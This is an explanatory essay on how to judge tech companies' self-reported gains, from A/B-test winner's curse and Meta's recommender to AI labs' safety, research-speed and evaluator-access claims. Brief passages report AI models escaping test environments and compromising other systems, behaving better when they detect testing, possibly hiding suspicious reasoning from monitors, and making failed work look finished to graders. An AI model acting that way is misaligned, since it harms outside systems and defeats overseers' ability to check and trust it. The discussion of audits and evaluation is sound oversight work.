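Suppose a company tests many features that each truly raise clicks by 1%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. It launches those with a measured gain above 1.96%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 17% pass, and their measured gains average 2.5%. The company was right to launch them, since they all work, but its figure is two and a half times the true gain. With 16 times as many users per test, the standard error falls to 0.25 points and the threshold to 0.49%. Then 98% of the features pass, with an average measured gain of 1.01%.

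According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a company that adds up the measured gains from its past winning experiments would overstate the total gain, even if it ran infinitely many experiments of the same size.

A company can correct for this by pulling each measured gain towards the average of all the features it tests:

$$\text{corrected gain} = w \times \text{measured gain} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

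Here $\mu$ is the average true gain and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across features. If $\mu$ is zero and both $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are 1 point, a measured gain of 2.5% becomes 1.25%.

Kessler applied this correction to Amazon's tests from 2023. The corrected total gain from launched features was 41% of the uncorrected sum (95% interval, 39 to 43%). The reduction ranged from about 42% in one product group to 80% in another, so a company relying on uncorrected results could also misjudge which teams were doing best.

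Kessler's estimate assumes that true gains follow a normal distribution, so it may understate the winners' gains. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested this type of correction on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The correction cut the average error, measured against the repeat results, by 12%. But it shrank the winners too much, because some features had bigger effects than a normal distribution would suggest. A version that shrinks large effects less cut the average error by 21%. If Amazon's features vary in the same way, its true total was probably more than 41% of the uncorrected sum.

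### Meta's 12.4% gain

The winner's curse matters most when the true gain is small compared with the noise. It probably explains little of the 12.4% gain that *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported for a new recommender at Meta.

Meta's older models used many hand-made inputs, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a topic. The new "generative recommender", which uses a neural network design called HSTU, treats a user's past actions as one long sequence and predicts what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Meta tested it in the retrieval stage of its system, which picks candidates from the whole catalogue, and the ranking stage, which puts them in order.

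| Change tested online | Main engagement metric | Main consumption metric |
|---|---|---|
| New ranking model | +12.4% | +4.4% |
| New retrieval model, added to the old ones | +6.2% | +5.0% |
| New retrieval model in place of the main old one | +5.1% | +1.9% |

The abstract gives only the largest of these six figures. The paper doesn't name the user actions behind either metric, and its main text gives no confidence interval, duration or number of users for the online tests. Readers have to assume that Meta ran a test big enough for a narrow interval, which a platform with billions of users can easily do.

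The paper is more informative about the old system. It compares several models on Meta's stored data using normalized entropy, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. Zhai and colleagues treat a drop of 0.001 as significant. For engagement, the production model scored 0.4982, a version built from two published designs scored 0.5053, and the generative recommender scored 0.4845. The production model was better than at least one public alternative, assuming Meta tuned both properly. Zhai and colleagues also enlarged the older type of model, which stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, so extra computing power alone probably doesn't explain the generative recommender's gain.

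HSTU itself may account for only a small part of the improvement, and treating recommendation as a sequence problem may have mattered more. In a smaller test on Meta's data, HSTU scored 0.4937 for engagement and an improved transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.4945. That difference is below the paper's own threshold for a meaningful result, although HSTU had a clearer lead on consumption, ran faster and used half the memory.

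These offline scores also predict the online gains poorly. Zhai and colleagues estimate that a drop of 0.001 in the score generally improves Meta's main metrics by 0.5%. By that rule, the new ranking model should have raised engagement by about 7% and consumption by about 10%, but the A/B test found increases of 12.4% and 4.4%.

Outsiders can rerun HSTU on public data. The paper reports an improvement of "up to 65.8%" over SASRec, a transformer-based recommender from 2018. That figure comes from book reviews, where SASRec scored 0.0156 and HSTU scored 0.0257. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the item a user chose appears nearer the top of a list of ten. The HSTU model that achieved this result had four times as many layers as SASRec. With equal numbers of layers, the gain was 40.6% on books and 10 to 16% on two sets of film ratings.

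Later comparisons have had mixed results. *eSASRec* (Tikhonovich, Spirina and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's HSTU code with an improved SASRec, training on earlier behaviour and testing on later behaviour. HSTU scored 20% higher on film ratings and 2% higher on the Kion dataset, but 27% lower on beer reviews, where a list of the week's most popular items also beat it. The test may have been unfair to HSTU, since the researchers tuned the main settings for a version of SASRec and reused them for HSTU.

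*SessionRec* (2025) put HSTU's central component into the same code as a comparable transformer and found that HSTU still did better. *Scaling New Frontiers* (2024) also found that HSTU was more accurate than the alternatives tested and improved more with size. But in *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025), the Russian technology company Yandex reported that a standard transformer matched an HSTU model with about 1.5 times as many parameters. That result comes from Yandex's own system, so outsiders can't check it either.

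The public tests suggest that HSTU is a good design but not consistently better than a strong transformer. They provide little evidence about the 12.4% figure, because the largest public dataset in these comparisons has about 20 million interactions, while Meta trained its models on the equivalent of 100 billion examples, and the paper's main argument is that its method keeps improving at that scale.

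### AlphaEvolve's data centres and its mathematics

Claims about a company's infrastructure, like frontier labs' measurements of their own research speed, concern work that outsiders never see. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) combines such claims with mathematical results that anybody can check. In the AlphaEvolve system, language models write programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and promising programs go into the prompts for the next round.

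Google used AlphaEvolve to find a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which VentureBeat calls "stranded resources". Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs constantly during the training of Google's Gemini models, by 23%. Google says this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

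The last two figures are consistent if the kernel used to take up about 5% of training time. Doing 1.23 times as much work per second cuts the kernel's running time by $1 - 1/1.23$, or about 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%, the overall saving. The 5% share is plausible, but only Google can confirm it.

Google doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured the 0.7%, how much the figure varies or how good the old rule was. It does say the new rule had been in use for more than a year, so a short-lived gain is unlikely. Google also had good reason to measure the saving carefully for its own planning. But Google Cloud now uses the figures to sell AlphaEvolve, listing them under "Proven impact at Google", and customers' existing software may be much better or worse than Google's was.

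Readers can check AlphaEvolve's mathematical results without trusting the company. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Anyone can expand the formulas and see whether they give the right product. It also found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. A computer can check the arrangement almost instantly by comparing all 175,528 pairs of spheres. If it passes, it is valid even if AlphaEvolve found it by luck after many failed attempts.

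*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator. For the spheres, that can be a short program anyone could write, but an outsider can't build a realistic evaluator for Google's scheduling rule without records of the jobs Google runs.

Correct results don't show that AlphaEvolve searches better than simpler methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other prompts the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully and has it generate more.

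Google keeps AlphaEvolve closed, so Gideoni and colleagues ran a similar open system, ShinkaEvolve, with the same $20 budget per problem as their simple methods. The first simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. The second also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. AlphaEvolve was far ahead on the sphere problem, with 593 spheres against 438, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents another open system, also had to rely on Google's published figures.

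How people set up a problem seemed to matter more than the search method. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the best known value for one problem from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

The scheduling rule saves the same 0.7% of computing whichever method found it. But a customer considering paying for AlphaEvolve would want to know whether $20 of simple sampling could have found the rule too, and only Google has the workload needed to test that.

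### What a company could publish

Companies can answer many of these doubts without releasing user data or code. The table lists five disclosures that outsiders could use. For each, a company has already published something similar or is known to collect the information.

| Disclosure | Doubt it would remove | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute levels before and after | A large percentage may describe a tiny change | Zhai and colleagues report that Meta's old retrieval model included the right item among 100 candidates 29.0% of the time, and the new one 36.9% |
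| A confidence interval | The gain may be due to chance | Kessler gives intervals for Amazon's gains but hides the metric |
| A public baseline run on the private data | The old system may have been weak | Zhai and colleagues tested published designs on Meta's data |
| The private system run on public data | The method may work only inside the company | Tikhonovich and colleagues could rerun HSTU on three public datasets |
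| Results from a long-term holdout group | The gain may fade, or may have been partly luck | Facebook teams keep such groups |

A holdout group is a small random set of users who stay on the old version after everyone else has switched. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* describes how most product teams on Facebook's main app hold back 1 to 5% of users for six months, then compare them with everyone else to measure the combined effect of all the features launched in that time. The comparison largely avoids the winner's curse because the teams don't use it to decide which features to launch. But engineers have to maintain the old versions, and some users go without improvements for months.

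Some of these disclosures are commercially sensitive. A company might not want competitors to know how often its users click on advertisements, but it could give a range, such as "between 1% and 2%". The company should also state how much tuning a public baseline received and how many versions it tested, since none of the five disclosures reveals either.

Readers would still have to trust the company's measurements, though more figures would give them more chances to spot a contradiction. Meta has already published much of what the table lists. It could add the interval, length and sample size of its 12.4% test in one sentence. Google could say what share of its computing resources was stranded before and after the new rule, and run both rules on a public record of data-centre jobs.

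## Safety and capability figures in frontier labs' reports

When a frontier lab releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which reports the lab's tests of the model. Many of these tests compare the new model with an older one on prompts that only the lab can see. In 2025, for example, OpenAI published such comparisons for factual errors, on prompts that resembled user traffic, and for responses in conversations about mental health. Labs now also publish estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research.

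### Reading a safety comparison

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini compares them with an earlier model, o1. One test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. On jailbreaks collected from people, o1 avoided an unsafe answer 97% of the time and o3 100%, rounded to the nearest percent. On StrongReject, a public set of forbidden requests, both models scored 97%.

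Unsafe answers to the first set therefore fell from about 3% to 0.5% or less. OpenAI wrote that the new models performed "approximately on par" with o1, which seems a fair summary of this result and the StrongReject one. It could instead have announced that o3 gave at least 80% fewer unsafe answers than o1, or, based on StrongReject, that nothing had changed.

The card's table of jailbreak results includes neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. If OpenAI used 100 prompts, o1 gave three unsafe answers and o3 gave none, which could easily be luck, but if it used 2,000, o1 gave about 60 and o3 at most ten, a difference that would be hard to attribute to luck. Outsiders could run both models on StrongReject while o1 was available, but not on the prompts OpenAI had collected.

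On made-up facts, the card reports both how often a model answers correctly and how often it invents something. Both rates can rise if a new model guesses at questions that the old one declined. A lab that published only the rate of correct answers could then report an improvement, while a critic who had only the rate of invented answers could report a decline.

### Tests built from old failures

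A random sample of traffic contains few conversations about rare and serious subjects. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a mental health crisis, a lab has to sample 500,000 to find 500. It is quicker to collect cases in which the current model answered badly and test the next model on those. This is a good way to check whether the lab has fixed known faults, but it makes the new model look better than it is.

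One reason is *regression to the mean*. When people pick out extreme results that were partly due to chance, repeat measurements tend to be closer to average. A language model can answer the same prompt badly once and well the next time.

Suppose a lab gives its old model 10,000 prompts, once each. The model fails 1% of the time on 9,000 easy prompts and 50% of the time on 1,000 hard ones. It will give about 590 bad answers, 90 to easy prompts and 500 to hard ones. The lab turns these 590 prompts into a test and runs the same model again. The expected number of failures is

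$$90 \times 0.01 + 500 \times 0.5 \approx 251,$$

or 43% of the test. The model failed on all 590 prompts the first time, so it now appears to have cut its failures by 57% without changing at all. A new model that was exactly as good would show the same "improvement".

The lab can avoid this mistake by running the old model again and using 43% as the baseline. But the test would still favor the new model, because its prompts were chosen from the old model's failures. Imagine that two models each always fail on 500 of the 10,000 prompts, and that they share only 100 of these failures. On this test, the old model fails 500 times and the new one 100 times. The lab can announce "80% fewer failures" even though the two models do equally well on the full set. If it had built the test from the new model's failures, the old model would have had 80% fewer failures.

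A fairer method is to choose conversations by what the user wrote, for example every message that mentions self-harm, without looking at the model's answer. Testers can also bias the comparison against the new model. If they attack it until they find prompts that work, and then try those prompts on the old model, the old one will probably look safer than it is.

Conversations about mental health are also hard to grade, because experienced clinicians may disagree about whether a reply to a distressed person was good enough. A lab should therefore publish how often its graders agreed, along with the failure rates.

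### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

OpenAI published two reports called *Research acceleration* in autumn 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the second, from November, estimates that AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

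The baseline here is the agents' own performance seven months earlier, on work that nobody outside OpenAI can see. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, explains how the company calculated its earlier success rates:

1. Researchers gave agents whatever tasks they chose, as part of their normal work. OpenAI's records cover most of this use, but not all of it.
2. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need for each. It did not time people doing them.
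3. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, where it could find evidence of the outcome.
4. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may differ. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could greatly affect the overall success rate because success varies widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a team delegated only these two types of task, and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents.

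The mix of tasks could also have shifted the other way. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks in each time band also became harder, the figures understate the agents' improvement.

Leaving out the uncertain cases can also distort the success rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the classifier found 300 successes, 350 failures and 350 cases it couldn't decide. The published success rate would be 300 out of 650, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%, depending on how the undecided tasks turned out. OpenAI could narrow this range by having people check a sample of those tasks.

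Then there is the classifier itself. If the true success rate is $s$, and the classifier misses a share $m$ of the successes and accepts a share $f$ of the failures, it will report

$$s(1-m) + (1-s)f.$$

If $m$ is 10% and $f$ is 15%, the reported rates of 23% and 46% correspond to true rates of about 11% and 41%, so the classifier would have understated the improvement. But newer agents may be better at making failed work look finished. If the share of failures that the classifier accepted doubled to 30% by October, the true rate in October would be only about 27%.

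Success rates also depend on whether they count tasks completed with human help. OpenAI reported in September that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A success rate that included these tasks would be more than twice as high as one that left them out. OpenAI also announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but in October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Human help may explain the difference, because OpenAI defined an intern as working under human direction.

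Other figures in the two reports measure how much the researchers use agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. OpenAI noted that the increase partly reflects factors such as a switch to more expensive models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures show that researchers find agents worth running, or at least that OpenAI lets them run a lot of agents. They don't measure how much of the output was useful, and some researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop".

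A better sign of real help may be that OpenAI researchers posted less in 2026 on the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical support. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. One team stopped holding office hours.

### From success rates to time saved

Even an accurate success rate doesn't tell us how much time agents save. Suppose a task would take a researcher $T$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the researcher spends $c$ hours writing the instructions and checking the result. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher then does the task by hand, the expected time is

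$$c + (1-p)T.$$

Delegating saves time only if the time spent on instructions and checking, $c$, is less than the success rate times the length of the task, $pT$. For a three-hour task, the limit is 41 minutes at a success rate of 23% and 83 minutes at 46%. Checking a subtle experiment could well take longer than that. But the researcher can do something else while the agent works, and a failed attempt may still contain useful code.

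In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI. This contrasted with its recent research showing that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. METR (2025) worried that people would take the trial result to mean that AI tools were not useful in general.

The trial used programmers who already worked on open-source software projects. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers then recorded how long the work took. OpenAI's records lack the protection that random assignment gives this trial and A/B tests.

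METR (2026) gives the results of this trial and a second one that began in August 2025. A positive number means tasks took longer with AI.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

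The programmers in the first trial thought AI had made them faster. In a later post about a survey, METR (2026) put the average error in their estimates at 40 percentage points. The programmers were experienced and were judging their own work on projects they knew well, so staff at an AI lab could probably make the same mistake.

The first result doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today, because the tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. METR believes that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but its second trial couldn't show how much faster. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems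 worse.

METR thinks the second trial understates the benefit because the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most. Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) criticises posts that treated the 18% as an established productivity gain.

METR released its data, so others could re-analyse it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. They made these predictions before METR assigned the tasks, so they may have had some ability to tell where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. The estimate for the programmer who seemed to benefit most was 25%, though the highest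 of dozens of individual results may be partly due to luck. Outsiders cannot re-analyse OpenAI's task records in this way.

Surveys are cheaper than trials and avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI. In METR's survey, published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group studied, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. OpenAI's November report includes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. That shows how much researchers value agents, but programmers in METR's first trial valued a tool that was slowing them down.

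### Counting code and delegated work

As a different measure of its research speed, Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this figure, and the results all suggested that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could produce. Others at METR disagree. Kwa also assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before.

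A simple example shows how much such assumptions matter. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, with code given a weight of one third. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

$$8^{1/3} = 2.$$

With a weight of one quarter, the same published "8×" means output rises by a factor of about 1.7. If the weight is one third but half of the new code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

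Anthropic also estimates how much of its research its Claude models lead. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the share of research it leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplies some of the ratings behind this estimate. The 26% figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic measures a share of all its research work, weighted by the time people would need, while OpenAI measures success on the tasks its researchers hand over.

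| Comparison | Baseline | Data | What the lab counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: fewer unsafe answers from o3 | o1 | Jailbreaks collected from people | Answers that are not unsafe |
| OpenAI: 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% in March 2026 | Tasks that researchers chose to delegate | Estimated successes without human help |
| Anthropic: 26% of research led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026 | Its own research and development work | Share of work, partly rated by Claude |
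| Anthropic: eight times as much code | Average for 2021 to 2024 | Code its staff merged | Amount of code per day |

The last comparison uses the most objective measure, since anyone at Anthropic with access to the records could repeat the count. It is also the least direct measure of how fast the research is going, which is what people want to know.

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

Outsiders can sometimes learn a fair amount from what a lab has made public. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

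Exploiting known software flaws is easier to test than finding new ones. An attempt to exploit a known flaw either works or fails, and several models can try the same flaw. The number of new flaws found depends partly on how much software the lab searched and how much it spent. To show that the new model was better at finding flaws, the lab would have to give an older model the same software, budget and expert help. Otherwise the older model is a neglected baseline, which might have found some of the same flaws with equal support.

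### When a lower figure suits the lab

Weak methods can produce capability figures that are too high or too low. A lab that wants customers or investors has reason to report large gains, but it may prefer a low figure when it has to decide whether a model is dangerous, because a high one could oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

When testers put little effort into getting a model to perform a dangerous task, the model looks safer than it would be in the hands of someone who worked hard at it, just as a poorly tuned baseline makes a new product look better. Small samples can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task might still succeed up to 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level, so it would be a mistake to report that the model "cannot" do the task.

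A lab might want its research speed figure to be high for one purpose and low for another. Fast research appeals to investors, but AI that greatly speeds up AI research is also one of the dangers that labs have promised to watch for. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

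Anthropic allowed METR to read the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, so "roughly 2" would have been more informative to the public.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to its sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

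Labs don't always skew their figures in the convenient direction. Anthropic thought its own estimate of research speed was probably too high, and a lab that exaggerates the danger of its models might attract customers who want the most powerful one. It makes sense to ask which way the method is likely to err, and whether that error would help or hurt the claim. If a lab tests its model for dangerous skills with little tuning and still finds them, the weak method makes the finding more convincing, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model lacks them.

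Vague thresholds make the problem worse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The policies often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so even an accurate test result may not show whether a model has crossed a company's threshold.

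### Reporting standards

Several groups have proposed standard forms for publishing test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines a form based on a review of 52 papers with a tool that tracks what companies and other testers disclose. The tool covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

Reports omitted at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, outsiders gave 16.6% of these details and developers gave none.

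The form also specifies what a score measures. One of its examples is the claim that GPT-5 achieved 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The score actually measures accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one test in that family, as published by a particular testing company. Someone comparing it with another lab's "MATH" score might be comparing two different tests.

Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported on the same pair, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Pairs with several reports are rare and may not be typical, but they suggest that a score from a single source could easily have been different if someone else had run the test. Most of these results are on named benchmarks, which are easier to repeat than a comparison on internal traffic.

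Reuel and colleagues list STREAM, an earlier proposal for how AI companies should report tests in their model reports, among the standards that cover only part of the problem. Their own tracking form is also limited, because it includes only items likely to appear in published documents. It omits pilot runs, commitments made before the test and changes made during it, which it leaves to other records such as preregistration. A company could therefore fill in every field without revealing how many versions it tried or how much it had tuned the old model.

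A general form also can't cover every weak point in a particular claim. For OpenAI's 46%, the most useful additions would be the share of tasks with an uncertain outcome, the mix of task types in March and October, and how often human reviewers agreed with the classifier. OpenAI could publish these without describing any of its research. It has called for rules requiring companies to publicly track how far AI is automating their research, and those rules would be more useful if they included details like these.

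Better forms help only with results that a lab decides to publish. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz discusses incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the labs for disclosing the incidents, but nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified them.

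## Reviewers given access inside the company

Some labs let selected outsiders see material they don't publish. These reviewers can read test logs, question staff and sometimes run the old model beside the new one. A reviewer checking the invented claim of "40% fewer errors than our previous model" could find out things customers can't, such as how many candidates the company rejected or when it chose its definition of an error. Reviewers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public gets the conclusion but little of the evidence. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, who deserves more trust than the company only if they saw enough and were free to report it.

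### What reviewers can ask for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a reviewer's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

With *black-box* access, a reviewer can question the model and read its answers, and perhaps its written reasoning. The company may also supply earlier versions of the model, or a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. With *grey-box* access, the reviewer can also see some of the model's internal calculations and train it further on their own data. With *white-box* access, the reviewer can see and change all of the model's internal states.

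Deeper access can make a measurement more precise. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. Each run shows only whether one answer was right, so estimating the 60% to within 10 points takes about 100 runs. A reviewer who can see the probability the model assigns to each option can read the 60% directly, at least if the model answers without reasoning first. Deeper access also helps when a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Apollo Research (2026), a non-profit that tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have white-box access for this reason.

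A company can share information about its training data, the settings of the released product, its safeguards and its own test results. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure for each. The table applies their levels for test results to the "40%" claim.

| Level | What the reviewer learns about the company's tests | In the "40%" example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Assertions, such as yes-or-no answers | The company confirms that no other test contradicts the result |
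| Substantial | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | 500 prompts per system, with 25 and 15 errors |
| Comprehensive | Full reports and transcripts | Every answer and grade, so the reviewer can recount the errors |

Time is often the scarcest of the three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In less than three weeks, evaluators can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer review takes more of the company's staff time and may delay a release. If the model changes during the review, the evaluators will also have tested something slightly different from what customers get.

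Charnock and colleagues combine the first two parts into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, and AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

These levels of access don't suit a comparison with a private baseline well, because the reviewer hardly needs to see inside either model. Black-box access to both versions and comprehensive information about the tests would be far more useful than white-box access to the new version alone. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies keep superseded models available to evaluators, so that others can repeat a test. But they designed their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and their lists don't include how an older system was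 tuned or how many candidates were discarded, so a reviewer of the "40%" claim would have to ask for both.

Companies have some reason to be careful. An evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and part of its design, and an evaluator who reviews several labs might carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file.

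### METR's reviews

METR, which ran the trials of programmers' productivity, has done several of these reviews. For its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR assessed whether the model could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users cannot see in full, and answered a list of questions about the model and its training. METR also ran its own tests and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways.

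Part of that conclusion depended on what OpenAI told METR. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, for example, the reasoning METR read would have been much weaker evidence. METR could ask about this but couldn't inspect the training. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything.

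In one review that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This is the minimal level in the table above, since METR had only OpenAI's statement and did not see the results. The attestation still has some value, because a company takes a bigger risk by signing a specific false statement than by staying silent.

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its method for assessing the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, rather than to test the model themselves. To estimate what a malicious user could do with the model, OpenAI had trained versions of it to be more dangerous. The reviewers read unpublished drafts of the risk assessment and sent back criticisms and recommendations, about half of which OpenAI reported acting on. Such a review can catch a badly designed test, but the reviewers depended on OpenAI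 to run the test as described. Because the model is public, other researchers can at least repeat the training and see whether they can make the model more dangerous than OpenAI did.

METR has had access to more of the underlying argument at Anthropic. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work, including test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count this among the first real audits of a frontier lab. In another case METR read an unredacted safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. A reviewer can do this without revealing any secrets, and readers of the redacted version can't judge it for themselves.

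Even with full access, a reviewer can't immediately verify everything a company shares. METR's analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked ahead to more capable models and relied partly on private statements from OpenAI about its plans. In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

### Evaluators with desks at the lab

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier labs promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. One argument for this is that most outside tests had covered only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Such tests also don't cover the company's own procedures,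 such as whether its monitoring reaches every model in use.

More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how AI labs should give evaluators access inside the company. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They also ask labs to admit several organisations and let each report where it disagrees.

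OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the evaluators have described their part:

- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it wants to know how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
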